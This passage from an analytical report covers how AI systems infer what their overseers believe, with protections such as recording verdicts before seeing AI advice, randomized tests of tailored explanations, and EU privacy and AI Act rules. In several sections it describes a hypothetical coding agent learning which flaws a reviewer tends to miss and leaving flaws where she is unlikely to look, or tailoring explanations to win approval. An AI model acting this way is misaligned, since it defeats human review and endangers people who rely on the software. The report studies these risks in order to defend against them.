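Anonymity also makes it harder for an author to challenge an evaluator who has a conflict of interest or is unusually harsh. An organization could record who judged each piece of work and let an independent person check the record after a complaint.

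### Inspecting and editing the user model

An AI system that tells people what it has inferred about them gives them a chance to object. Monteiro and colleagues built such a tool for their study of ChatGPT users. It shows each inference with a confidence score, an estimate of how sensitive the inference is, and links to the messages it was based on. In one version of the sick-leave example from the first section, the user mentions that she can still send a client some work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

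Some participants wanted misleading inferences corrected or removed. Others did not mind the system having accurate inferences but wanted to restrict who else could use them. These preferences call for different controls, because correcting an inference does not restrict who can use it.

Correcting the user model can be a mistake for an overseer. Suppose a coding agent wrongly thinks that a reviewer is an expert on timing flaws. If she corrects it, the agent may give her clearer explanations, but it also learns which flaws she is likely to miss. She would be safer leaving the error in place, although the agent's explanations would then assume knowledge she lacks. It would be better to let a separate assistant know what she finds difficult and keep this from the agent whose work she reviews.

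A system may still use information from a stored profile after the profile's text is deleted. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing a user's history with a summary of key facts reduced the extraction of planted strings by 64% to 76%, with almost no loss of personalization. However, UMPeek still inferred stored facts from an agent's choices. Anyone who deletes a fact should therefore also check that the agent's behavior changes.

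Editing a model's internal estimate is riskier. Belief Self-Distillation could change such estimates, but it often changed several at once. A developer who tried to make a model assume that every reviewer is careful might also change how the model treated harmful requests.

### Recording a verdict before seeing AI advice

An overseer can limit the influence of an AI's explanation by writing down her own verdict, with reasons, before reading it. The AI must not see her verdict, or it could write its explanation to answer her doubts.

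Advice can still influence people who have already formed a view, as Herdağdelen and colleagues found with causal-inference specialists. Few of the specialists mentioned this influence when explaining their choices, but comparing their choices before and after the advice revealed it.

Some reviewers would change their minds without any advice, as people in Park and colleagues' study changed some of their survey answers after two weeks. To measure the effect of the advice, an organization would need to compare reviewers who received it with others who took a second look without it. It would also need some cases with known answers, to identify reviewers who benefited from the advice by changing a wrong verdict to a right one.

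Recording first verdicts is especially useful for panels. In the earlier example of nine analysts, following the same agent made each analyst more accurate but made their majority vote less accurate. A vote on their first verdicts would have avoided that loss. The panel could then review any case in which the agent disagreed with the majority.

The main drawback is the extra time it takes. AI help made the specialists faster and less prone to serious errors, and an overseer who has to reach a verdict alone gives up part of that benefit at first. If she is busy, she may also write down a hasty guess and rely on the AI to correct it, and then her first verdict would add little independent information.

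### Comparing verdicts on tailored and untailored work

To test whether tailoring changes verdicts, an organization could randomly give some reviewers an explanation written for them and others an explanation of the same program written without information about the reader. Some programs should contain planted flaws, because otherwise a higher approval rate could mean either that the tailored explanation misled reviewers or that it helped them understand a sound program. Helpful tailoring should raise approval of sound programs but not of flawed ones.

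Such a test needs many reviews. A standard formula for the number of reviews per version is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates for flawed programs with the two versions of the explanation. The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If reviewers approve 30% of flawed programs with the untailored explanation and 40% with the tailored one, the organization needs about 350 reviews of each version. With 43 of each, the rates would have to differ by almost 30 percentage points for the same chance of detection.

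The persuasion experiment described in the first section included only 43 games in which o3 lacked information about people's beliefs, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from tailoring.

The comparison would also miss harm that both versions cause. If a long list of confident claims misleads every reviewer equally, the two approval rates will be the same. Adding a group that receives the program with no explanation would reveal this harm, but would require still more reviews and deprive some reviewers of useful information.

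### How the GDPR treats inferred beliefs

European law protects some inferred beliefs, depending on their subject. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing personal data that reveal certain sensitive facts, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* quotes the list, which includes political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation.

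On August 1, 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection extends to information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Anti-corruption rules had required a person to publish details about a partner. As datenschutz notizen explains, the partner's name could reveal that the person lived with someone of the same sex. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* notes that the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", not only data about sexual orientation.

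Under this reading, a company that uses someone's posts about music to estimate her politics is processing sensitive data, even if she never mentioned politics. It is less clear how strong a clue has to be. A partner's name often reveals a person's sexual orientation, whereas GPT-4o inferred political alignment from non-political arguments only somewhat more accurately than guessing. If any clue counted, almost everything people write might become sensitive data as models improved.

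The European Commission considered changing the treatment of sensitive data but dropped the idea from its proposed GDPR amendments, according to *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025). The proposal still contained new exceptions to Article 9. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that one of them would let sensitive data remain in AI systems when removing it would take disproportionate effort, which would weaken protection for inferred data too.

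### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU AI Act restricts a narrower set of inferences, based on biometric data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban in Article 5(1)(g) applies only when five conditions hold together:

- someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- it is a biometric categorization system
- it puts individual people into categories
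- it does so on the basis of their biometric data
- it infers a listed characteristic, such as race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, or sexual orientation

The ban would cover a system that analyzes people's photographs to guess their politics and send them political messages, but not one that makes the same guess from their social media activity, because that activity is not biometric data. It also does not cover analysis of a whole group that does not single out individuals.

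The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list eye tracking and typing patterns as behavioral biometrics, but do not treat the content of written text as biometric. An AI system that inferred a judge's religion from her gaze could therefore fall under the Act's ban on inferring religion from biometric data, while one that inferred it from her rulings would not.

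The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the amendments added prohibitions to Article 5, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that they did not remove any rules already in force. The amendments also delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. This delay matters here because systems that infer sensitive attributes from biometric data usually count as high-risk when the Act does not ban them.

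### Why the law rarely protects an overseer's suspicions

Neither Article 9 of the GDPR nor Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act normally covers an auditor's suspicion that file A contains an error, because the suspicion is not a political opinion or a religious or philosophical belief and does not concern her health. The table shows how these two rules, and the AI Act's separate workplace ban, apply to some examples.

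| What an AI system infers | Evidence | GDPR Article 9 | AI Act bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's religion | Her published writing | Applies | Do not apply |
| A judge's religion | Her eye movements | Applies | Probably apply |
| An auditor suspects file A | The files she opens | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| A reviewer has noticed a flaw | Her eye movements at work | Does not apply | Probably do not apply |
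| A reviewer intends to reject a program | Her eye movements at work | Does not apply | May apply |

The last row depends on Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers both emotions and intentions, but only when the system infers them from biometric data. The guidelines also define a workplace broadly enough to include contractors and people working online. The ban might cover inferring an intention to reject a program, but probably not a belief that the program has a flaw. It would not apply to an agent that relied only on her comments and the list of files she opened, because these are not biometric data.

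The GDPR's ordinary rules still apply, because an estimate of what an identifiable reviewer believes is personal data. A company needs a legal basis for processing the estimate. If it does not have the reviewer's consent, it may be able to claim a legitimate interest that outweighs hers.

These ordinary rules may become weaker. On October 21, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the GDPR amendments. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data and still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. The campaign group noyb (2026) argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* that the Council's text would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company processes personal data "in the context of AI". People would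 keep a right to object in some cases. If noyb's reading is correct, a company could more easily justify profiling the people who review its AI system's work.

Adding professional judgments to the list in Article 9 would only partly close the gap, because privacy law mainly protects the person whose data a company uses. A reviewer could give explicit consent to a coding agent's profile of her because the profile makes the agent's explanations easier to follow. Her consent would make the profile lawful under Article 9, but the people who rely on the program would still be at risk from any flaws the agent left where she was unlikely to look.
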